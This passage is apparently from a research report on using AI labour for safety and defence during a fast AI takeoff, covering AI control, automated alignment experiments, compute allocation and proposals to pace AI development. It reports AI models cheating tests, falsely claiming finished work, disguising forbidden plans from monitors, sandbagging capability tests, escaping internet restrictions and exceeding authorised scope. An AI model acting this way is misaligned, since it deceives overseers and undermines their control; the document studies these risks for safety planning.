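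An AI that selectively sabotaged defence work would be excellent at AI research and disappointing at defence. An honest AI might show the same gap, because companies train hardest on programming and AI research and those skills are easier to score. Cotra hopes companies would have to disclose enough about such a gap that the news would spread widely and persuade governments to slow development. Even then, people would have to build the defences without much help from AI.

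Cotra doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. She is fairly optimistic about AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of an AI while preventing it from doing serious harm, even if it is misaligned. One method is to have a second AI monitor everything the first does. She expects control to work for early systems that are not yet vastly superhuman.

### How much would checking slow the work?

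Cotra thinks that checking everything AI does would limit how fast people can build defences, but that if they stopped checking, they would give AI the power to take over.

Suppose a piece of defensive research takes a person ten hours. If AI did it instantly but a person then needed two hours to check it, the work would go only five times as fast. Capability research often needs less checking, because people can usually tell from a model's scores when a new training method doesn't work.

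People could check only a sample of an AI's work. If they examine one piece in ten, chosen at random, and the AI sabotages 50 pieces, they have a 99.5% chance of examining at least one sabotaged piece. But if the AI sabotages only the one piece that matters most, they have a 90% chance of missing it. Sampling is a good way to find out whether an AI is generally trustworthy, but it doesn't adequately protect a critical vaccine design or safety test, which people should check every time.

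AI can do some of the checking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate of how much extra compute its new monitoring uses. If every task needs 20% more compute, a company with a fixed number of chips can do about 83% as much work as before, which is a much smaller loss than having people check everything. But catching misbehaviour is only part of the problem, since an AI with no bad intentions can still produce research that is wrong.

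### Research with a score and research that rests on judgement

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. The first kind aims to improve a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. The second includes most of the natural sciences, where evaluation is less clear-cut but researchers can still settle many disagreements by running another experiment. The third, which he calls conceptual research, includes philosophy and much of futurism, where people can only think about the answer and argue over it. Humanity has a good record of judging experimental science, but a weaker one of judging conceptual research.

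Alignment research includes all three. A researcher can measure how often a model flatters its users and run experiments to find out why. But deciding whether the results mean a much more capable model would be safe is partly conceptual.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because experimental alignment research could help with the rest. If AI could do only the experimental work, but do it as well as top experts, people could use it to run huge numbers of tests on methods for checking AI's work, such as having two AIs debate an answer in front of a human judge, or reading a model's internal workings. The methods that passed could then help people evaluate conceptual research. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do biology or business strategy have to solve similar evaluation problems. This help might come too late if companies automated AI research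 long before they automated biology.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. At each step, someone has to combine all the evidence to estimate whether the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is wrong, developers might deploy a dangerous system believing it is safe.

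Errors in individual studies are one way this could happen. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, it might put a secret test of a model's honesty in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model could work out the test's purpose from the name. Current models are also not reliably honest about difficult work. When developers gave them impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

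Combining good studies can also go wrong. Suppose five studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is one in 100,000. But if copies of the same AI ran all five, and there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes every study misleading, the chance is at least one in 20. More studies by the same AI would not bring it below that.

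Most sciences can recover from shared errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a shared error, because a mistake could lead people to release an AI they can't stop.

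This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's approach, since even experimental work involves many small judgements about what to test and how to interpret the results. It is a weaker argument against using AI at all, because human researchers share assumptions too, and in a short window they would have time to test far fewer of them.

### An experiment with ten alignment failures

The best evidence on the easier kind of safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, seeking power, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three human researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

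For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. An agent would propose a training method, write it up and submit its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks.

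The rules made it hard to get a good score without fixing the problem. Agents never saw the test questions and couldn't train the small model to copy a stronger one. The overall score was a geometric average, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The rules also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

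On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost all cases, to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas. These covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to get ahead. The conditions were very different, however:

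| | AI researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Five agents per problem | 28 people, who submitted 30 ideas |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours each |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods behind each winner | No chance to revise an idea after testing |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent, plus chips for training | $150 per person |

The best of 150 noisy scores will partly reflect luck, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of skill. The result is more informative about cost. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the training chips, while a person working the full eight hours cost $1,200. People could choose what to measure, let agents try hundreds of methods, and then study the best ones.

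The agents didn't seem to need people to suggest a direction. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. But people had chosen the problems and the benchmarks, which is a large part of directing the research.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others created training data that imitated the benchmarks, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

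A smaller experiment came closer to the companies' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models' capabilities differed by just two points on Epoch AI's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. During an intelligence explosion, the gap between a trusted model and its successor might be much larger.

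Neither experiment shows that AI could align a system much more capable than itself. The agents had a list of known failures and a way to score each one. A more capable system might fail in ways nobody has thought to measure, or might recognise the test and behave well only during it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

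Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days. If each test took two days instead of half an hour, researchers could run about a hundredth as many. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research would then improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

### Would companies assign the labour?

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies never move much of their AI labour from capability research to safety. In her example, a company has AI labour equal to 100,000 very smart people and puts 100 of them on safety. That might be more safety researchers than it had before, but 99.9% of the labour would still be doing other work, and the company's models would be improving much faster than the small safety team had ever had to deal with.

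Competition makes companies likely to use AI labour for purposes other than defence. When AI labour is most useful for safety, it is also most useful for getting ahead of rivals. Companies can also sell it to customers, most of whom want ordinary products rather than biodefence or moral philosophy. Cotra adds that a company's leaders might use it to gain power for themselves.

A company might also spend much of a short window debating whether to reassign its AI labour, because large organisations find sudden changes difficult. Cotra would therefore like companies to gradually raise the share of AI labour they assign to defence as AI improves. She also wants them to report how much of their staff's time, their internal AI labour and their effort adapting models for particular tasks goes to safety, and how much goes to capability.

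Carlsmith worries that the plan could even do harm, because a company might justify building a dangerous system by saying that it will help with safety, then use it mostly for something else. Without a public commitment, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening until it was too late.

### What have companies promised?

At the time of Cotra's interview in October 2025, the companies' plans contained no figures for how much labour would go to safety. No leading company appears to have publicly promised a minimum share since.

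Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers divide their compute, and the company has at least published a measurement of its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. If Anthropic gave safety the same share of 100,000 AI workers, 6,000 would work on safety, 60 times as many as in Cotra's example. But the figure covers a single week, and Anthropic can change the share at any time.

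OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

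The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of today's compute will be less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. To make a useful promise, a company would commit a fixed share of its compute to safety even as its total grows, define what counts as safety, and let an outsider check.

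The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety once a model reaches 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and more after that. The best models are now at about 167, so at 14 points a year they would reach 205 in almost three years. That seems very late for the trigger because, as ptd concedes, AI outperforms top experts at about 210 in the AI Futures Project's model. At the same pace, that is only four months after 205.

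Wiblin suggested to Cotra that AI companies could sign a contract to use half their compute for safety, so that none would lose ground to the others. She thought this would probably run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would avoid that problem, but someone would have to define safety research, and much of it also helps sell products. For example, customers also want a model that invents fewer facts, so a company could meet its quota with work it would have done anyway. Cotra thinks regulators would need to ask individual teams what they were doing and understand the answers, which would take much more technical expertise than they have now.

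### What would diverting the labour cost?

If a company moves a share θ (theta) of its AI labour from capability research to safety, the pace of its capability research falls to:

(1 − θ)^λ

Here λ is the returns to research labour, as in the growth law. If the company moves half its labour out of capability research, that research continues at 0.5^1.4, or 38%, of its former pace if λ is 1.4, and at 71% if λ is 0.5.

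The last column below shows how much longer it would take to reach T*, the time when the growth law breaks down. It uses the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. Li and colleagues calculated a T* of 16.65 months for those estimates. They show that diverting a constant share θ multiplies T* by (1 − θ)^−λ, which delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

| Labour moved to safety | Pace of capability research if λ = 1.4 | If λ = 0.5 | Delay to T* if λ = 1.4 |
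|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 17 hours |
| 6% | 92% | 97% | 1.5 months |
| 25% | 67% | 87% | 8 months |
| 50% | 38% | 71% | 27 months |
| 80% | 11% | 45% | 12 years |

In Cotra's example, putting 100 of the 100,000 workers on safety would delay the company's capability progress by less than a day. Putting half of them on safety would give safety research 500 times as many workers, and capability would take about 2.6 times as long to reach any given level. By the time capability reached that level, safety researchers would have done about 1,300 times as much work as the team of 100 would have done in the shorter time.

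The extra work might not produce 1,300 times as much progress, because some of it would be duplicated and some steps have to follow others. Cotra notes that a deep theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each building on the last. A hundred AIs might find each insight sooner, but they couldn't start on the next one until they had found it.

If λ is low, diverting workers slows the company's capability research less, but it also gains less time. The effect also depends on compute for experiments. In the earlier example where labour and experimental compute contribute equally, moving half the workers but none of the compute would leave capability research at 62% of its former pace. But safety researchers also need to run experiments, so they might achieve little without their own share of the chips.

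Li and colleagues also model a race between capability and oversight. In their model, oversight research has its own returns to labour and gets harder at its own rate. Subtracting that rate from the returns gives an exponent like ε in the growth law. If this exponent is lower for oversight than for capability, oversight falls further and further behind as T* approaches, whatever constant share of labour it gets, and if it is higher, oversight pulls ahead even with a small share. The share determines the final ratio of oversight to capability only if the two exponents are equal.

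The window would probably close well before T*, and until then a larger share could make a great difference. Someone should measure how quickly safety research responds to extra labour. The experiments by Chen and colleagues offer a way to start, at least for failures that can be scored.

Diverting a rising share of labour would slow capability growth more than diverting a constant share. With the same estimates, capability would grow at a steady percentage rate instead of exploding if the company diverted 47% of its labour once software was ten times better, and 85% once it was a thousand times better. Oversight could still fall behind, however. In an example from Li and colleagues, almost all the labour eventually goes to oversight, but the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero because oversight gets harder too quickly.

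Labour for safety research could come from capability research or from compute that now serves customers, two options that Gan (2026) compares in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Greenblatt roughly guesses that customers use about a quarter of OpenAI's compute. If that is right, giving all of it to safety would raise safety's share by about 25 percentage points without slowing capability research. But customers would lose their services, and the company would lose the income that pays for its chips.

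Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But Gan finds that taking it from customers sacrifices less if reaching the end of takeoff would greatly improve the services they get, because any delay would then mean a large loss. In the model's central case, using customers' compute for safety, mostly early on, reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. Gan's more useful finding for planning is that little is lost by committing early, even before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. This finding doesn't hold if the safety work also speeds up capability.

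### Could outsiders do the work instead?

If companies won't assign AI labour to defence, outsiders might buy it. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought that in a few years most of it might go to AI labour instead, and that the foundation might spend billions of dollars this way very quickly during an intelligence explosion.

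At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, $1 billion would run about 28,500 AI researchers day and night for a year, not counting the cost of chips for their experiments. That is a lot by the standards of today's safety research, but far fewer than the 2 million to 200 million that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI might be able to run.

The money is useless if companies won't sell access to their best models. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep a model to itself to protect its secrets, or because its own research is a more valuable use of the chips. Outsiders already lack some of the best tools, such as the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use.

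Cotra expected outsiders to have fairly good access at the start of an intelligence explosion. In 2025, she thought the leading companies were within about a month of each other, which put pressure on them to sell what they had. A self-accelerating loop could turn the same one-month lead into a larger difference in software. Suppose two companies follow the growth law with ε = 0.39, one month apart. The leader's software is 17% better than its rival's when the leader is 16 months from T*, and 2.8 times as good when it is two months away. The leader would then have less reason to fear losing customers, so outsiders may need to buy early.

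Even if companies keep selling, the price could rise sharply. Cotra suggests that foundations invest in chip makers or other companies whose value would rise with demand for compute. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and the price of compute triples. If it holds cash, it can buy only a third as much AI labour as before. If half its money is in shares that also triple, it can buy two-thirds as much. The shares might not keep pace, and the foundation would lose money if demand for AI collapsed.

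Owning chips would be a more direct hedge. A foundation could rent them out in normal times and use them for safety research when needed. It would still need a good model to run on them, so it might have to make a deal with an AI company in advance or settle for an open-weight model several months behind the best models.

Outside researchers have very little compute of their own. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes a free service for them with 80 A100 chips, an older type than the ones Chen and colleagues used. That may be enough for many experiments on small models, but not for running a large AI workforce or training anything close to the best systems.

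Foundations could be as slow to act as companies. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee would typically propose a grant, which might then go through two to four layers of approval, and nobody would want to approve a billion dollars that way. Wiblin imagined the foundation's leaders hesitating for a long time, because spending $10 billion on a false alarm would leave them with no money when it was really needed. The decision to spend may be harder still if AI becomes excellent at mathematics or safety research but remains poor at the foundation's own work, because staff would then have less direct experience of how useful AI had become.

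A foundation can reduce these delays by building up its spending on AI labour now. Cotra suggests keeping separate accounts for this spending, regularly testing which grantees' work AI can do, and moving money towards fields where AI does well. If AI proved very good at mathematics, for example, the foundation could fund more mathematical approaches to safety. Its staff would then know what to buy, and roughly how much they could use, before deciding whether to spend a billion dollars.

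## Can the passage be slowed, and at what cost?

Some defences take longer to build than a short window would last, however much AI labour goes into them. People could still finish them in time if they lengthened the window by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow or, at the extreme, stopping their growth.

Suppose AI would escape human control after ten more years of progress at the old pace. If research went ten times as fast, people would have one year to prepare. If a cap held it to twice the old pace, they would have five years, two more than they would need to build the mask factory from the earlier example.

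A cap adds much less time if progress accelerates gradually than if it jumps. This example uses the growth law with ε = 0.39 and assumes that people lose control once software is 100 times better. If software starts out improving threefold a year, it reaches that point in 1.9 years without a cap and about 2.5 years with one. The difference is small because the cap has no effect until the pace doubles, which takes 14 months. If full automation immediately makes research 2.3 times as fast, the same cap lengthens the window from about 10 months to 25.

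Who accepts the limit also matters. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival stops alone, the rival reaches the same point three months later and carries on. However long the leader waits, it delays the most advanced AI by three months at most, and a company that didn't stop is then in front. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the rival takes six months to catch up, but the most advanced AI is still only three months behind where it would have been.

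According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei thinks that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. If so, the US companies could together delay by six to 12 months at most before Chinese models caught up, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

### What people have proposed

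Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if there were clear warning that vastly superhuman AI was 12 months away, she would want the world to take 10 or 20 years over the transition. She would rather society increased AI capabilities slowly, with many small pauses, than stopped for ten years and restarted, because a restart could bring a sudden jump. She doesn't think the earliest stopping point is necessarily the best, because going a little further might produce AI that is much better at biodefence and still controllable.

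Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for much less time. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. In his view, the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them. His September plan begins with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

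On 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limits, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, and they would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

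The effect of a wait depends on how long models take to train. Research continues during the wait using older models, but the AI systems doing it are upgraded less often. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues' model, with three months for training, the total number of software doublings grows 3.7-fold a year. Adding Anthropic's 14 days would reduce this to 3.1-fold, and adding 90 days to 1.9-fold. If companies learned to train models in hours, a 90-day wait would still limit them to about four generations a year, but a 14-day wait would allow 26.

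The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule, since methods that make a model more reliable often make it more useful for research too.

An open letter by AI company employees, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for a more preliminary step, an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Building these tools would not slow AI development, but it would let governments do so later.

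Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, but they don't propose a number. They also want governments to work with data centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research workloads, and to prepare these measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar limit on yearly capability growth in 2023.

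The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo explained in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In the plan, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Each country regulates its own companies. Developers publish how they train their models, which helps safety researchers and lets other companies catch up. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI that outperforms the top human experts, and they can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

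Even under Plan A, change would not feel slow. In that scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think there is a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

| Proposal | How it slows progress | When it would start | Who would enforce it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Steady steps and small pauses | On a clear warning | Not specified | 9 to 19 years |
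| Amodei, September | Shared standards and limits | Now | Companies, then governments | 1 to 2 years |
| Amodei, November | Waiting period and safety thresholds | With each powerful new model | US government | Depends on training times and thresholds |
| Employees' letter | Tools for a later slowdown | Tools now, slowdown undecided | Governments | None directly |
| Chan and colleagues | Possible cap on capability growth | As evidence of danger appears | Governments | Depends on the cap |
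| Plan A | Ban on intelligence explosions | When the US and China agree, perhaps in 2028 or 2029 | Each country, with checks by others | About 10 years |

The figures in the last column are goals, not predictions. Amodei's two-year goal is hard to reconcile with his estimate of the US lead. If Chinese companies are only six to 12 months behind, a slowdown in democratic countries alone can't safely provide that much time. He would need China's cooperation, a longer lead, or both.

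### What companies stopped in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report that month, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reasoning follows from how quickly a company that stops alone could fall behind its rivals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier proposed that companies promise not to advance faster than they safely could, unless this would make them fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, that exception could apply almost all the time.

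Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work later in the year:

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins at three real organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
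| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions on 20 September | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model exceeded its authorised scope | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks, to January |

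News reports give different reasons for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused after an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. By mid-November, OpenAI had arranged for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that OpenAI had resumed training on that scale or was planning to.

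Companies can evidently pause large training runs at short notice. But most of these pauses followed incidents rather than signs of accelerating research, and those of known length lasted weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. A pause may also delay progress by less time than it lasts, because researchers can use the time to plan a better run.

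Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest to what Amodei proposed, because it wasn't a response to an incident. The company wants to improve its security and the new model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace, six weeks brings as much progress as about 11 weeks did at the old rate.

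Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend to moderate their work, not stop it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

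Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a two-year delay.

### How could anyone check compliance?

A cap on capability growth is the most direct limit, but it would be hard to enforce. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic, METR still couldn't tell whether the company was moving at more or less than twice the old rate. A company could also evade the cap by making its models look weaker in tests.

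Limits on computing power are easier to check because chips are physical objects, and advanced AI needs a lot of them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification could then work roughly as follows:

- Countries declare their data centres, and inspectors compare the number of chips with manufacturing and sales records.
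- Devices in the data centres help inspectors tell whether the chips are training new models or serving customers.
- Some data centres receive equipment that lets them run existing models but not train new ones.
- Auditors examine the research workloads with tools that keep customers' conversations private.

The first set of verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But engineers still have to develop and test much of this equipment, so governments would need to start this work before they agreed on a limit.

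As an early measure, Kokotajlo suggests rules that might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, OpenAI uses about three-quarters of its compute for experiments and large training runs. Such a rule would cut that share by almost three-quarters. Inspectors could check compliance without measuring how capable the models were.

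A country might cheat by running a secret project on chips it didn't declare. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. It would have at most about 1% of the compute, and the open projects would stay far ahead, but it could still build something dangerous. If software keeps improving threefold a year, then in just over four years 1% of today's chips will be able to do what all of them can do now. Published research would help the secret project keep up with those improvements. A ten-year agreement would therefore need increasingly strict checks on smaller groups of chips.

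A waiting period needs less equipment. An evaluator inside a company could check which models its researchers had used and when, if the company provided complete records. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), doubts that Amodei's other requirements would constrain companies much, because a company can run the required tests and write the required risk report without doing either in good faith. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a different one as its real policy.

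### Would rivals and governments agree?

Other company leaders supported Amodei's September essay, but they didn't all commit to slower research. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can reduce misuse, but it doesn't slow the software loop, because a company can still use the model for its own research.

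Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position leaves each company to decide when to wait, so a cautious company could still lose ground to a less cautious one.

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts Trump's argument that "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. It could help outsiders check whether a company is being careful, but it doesn't limit how fast the company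 develops AI.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could improve the chances of a law, though Trump could veto it. Some members want to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar argues that slowing development down isn't enough.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show how much his opposition depends on China. If he still objected, the disagreement would be mainly about AI's benefits and whether anyone can build it safely.

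Chinese reactions to his version of pacing have been hostile. The state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The hostility is partly a response to the plan itself, which combines coordination with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These restrictions could lengthen the US lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the US wants the slowdown in order to stay ahead.

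The US and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A reporting channel could keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and officials who already know each other could negotiate faster in a crisis. Neither arrangement, as announced, limits AI development.

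Kokotajlo compares the cooperation that would be needed to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two countries spied on each other, but their officials were in constant contact and coordinated details as the war went on. He also thinks governments have a stronger reason to restrain AI than they had to restrain nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI might turn on it. That risk will only motivate leaders who believe it is real. A president who thinks the winner of the race will control superintelligence has much less reason to slow down than one who thinks nobody will.

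He now favours regulating AI in the US first, then inviting China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, since much of Chinese progress builds on American progress. If China only copied American work, it couldn't overtake a US that had stopped, and the US could gain much more time than the length of its lead by stopping alone. But Chinese companies also do original research, so they probably depend only partly on American progress. The extent of that dependence deserves more study because it determines how much time the US could gain before reaching any agreement with China.

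### Would unused chips cause a jump later?

A stop might delay most progress rather than prevent it. If companies kept building data centres during a ban on large training runs, they could train a much larger model as soon as the ban ended. Forecasters call this unused computing power a compute overhang.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of the size of the jump. If the compute available for training grows 4.5-fold a year, it becomes about 20 times larger during a two-year stop. On Epoch AI's index, a 20-fold increase in training compute corresponds to about 14 months of ordinary progress. If companies used all the extra compute as soon as the stop ended, it would have delayed progress by only about ten months. The jump would also give people less time to learn from intermediate models, which is one reason Cotra prefers small steps.

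This estimate assumes that software makes no progress during the stop. If researchers kept finding better algorithms and testing them in small experiments, the jump would be larger. But companies might build fewer data centres if the law prevented them from training larger models, and they would need time to learn to use so many chips in one run.

A gradual slowdown doesn't completely avoid the problem, because chips can still pile up if companies are allowed to use only some of them for research. Plan A therefore has countries limit the growth of computing power and, if the agreement breaks down, destroy the data centres built after it was made. Kokotajlo wants to return everyone to roughly where they were before the agreement, since a renewed race with ten or 100 times as much compute would be even faster. This would be difficult to carry out, because a government that expected a race to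 resume would badly want to keep its newest chips. The agreement would need a way to disable them without relying on the owner's goodwill.

### When is extra time worth most?

The worry about overhangs led some to argue for moving faster early on. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at OpenAI thought it safest to reach AGI soon and then move slowly to more powerful systems. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument for this view, though its two writers don't fully accept the argument.

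They mainly argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments often regulate in response to problems they can already see, and the public can get used to AI as it improves. If using spare chips now prevented a jump later, it might be worth reaching takeoff sooner to make it last longer.

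One commenter on the post guessed that pausing now would gain six months at today's level of AI and lose three months during takeoff. This is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30.

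The weakness in the argument is that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. Working faster can bring AI sooner, but how quickly it then improves depends largely on the technology. Using up spare chips would do little to slow an intelligence explosion driven by better software on the same chips. Early progress would also bring the danger closer without giving people a way to control the pace once it arrived.

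The basic claim about the value of time still seems right, but it now supports slowing down. AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, and researchers can study in real systems the kinds of misbehaviour that worry them, so months gained from now on would be much closer to the most valuable part of the passage than months gained in 2023 would have been. A short pause might be better still if it were saved for the point where AI can do most safety research but remains controllable. People would have to recognise that point when they reached it and have the means of pausing ready.

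### Who would control the brake?

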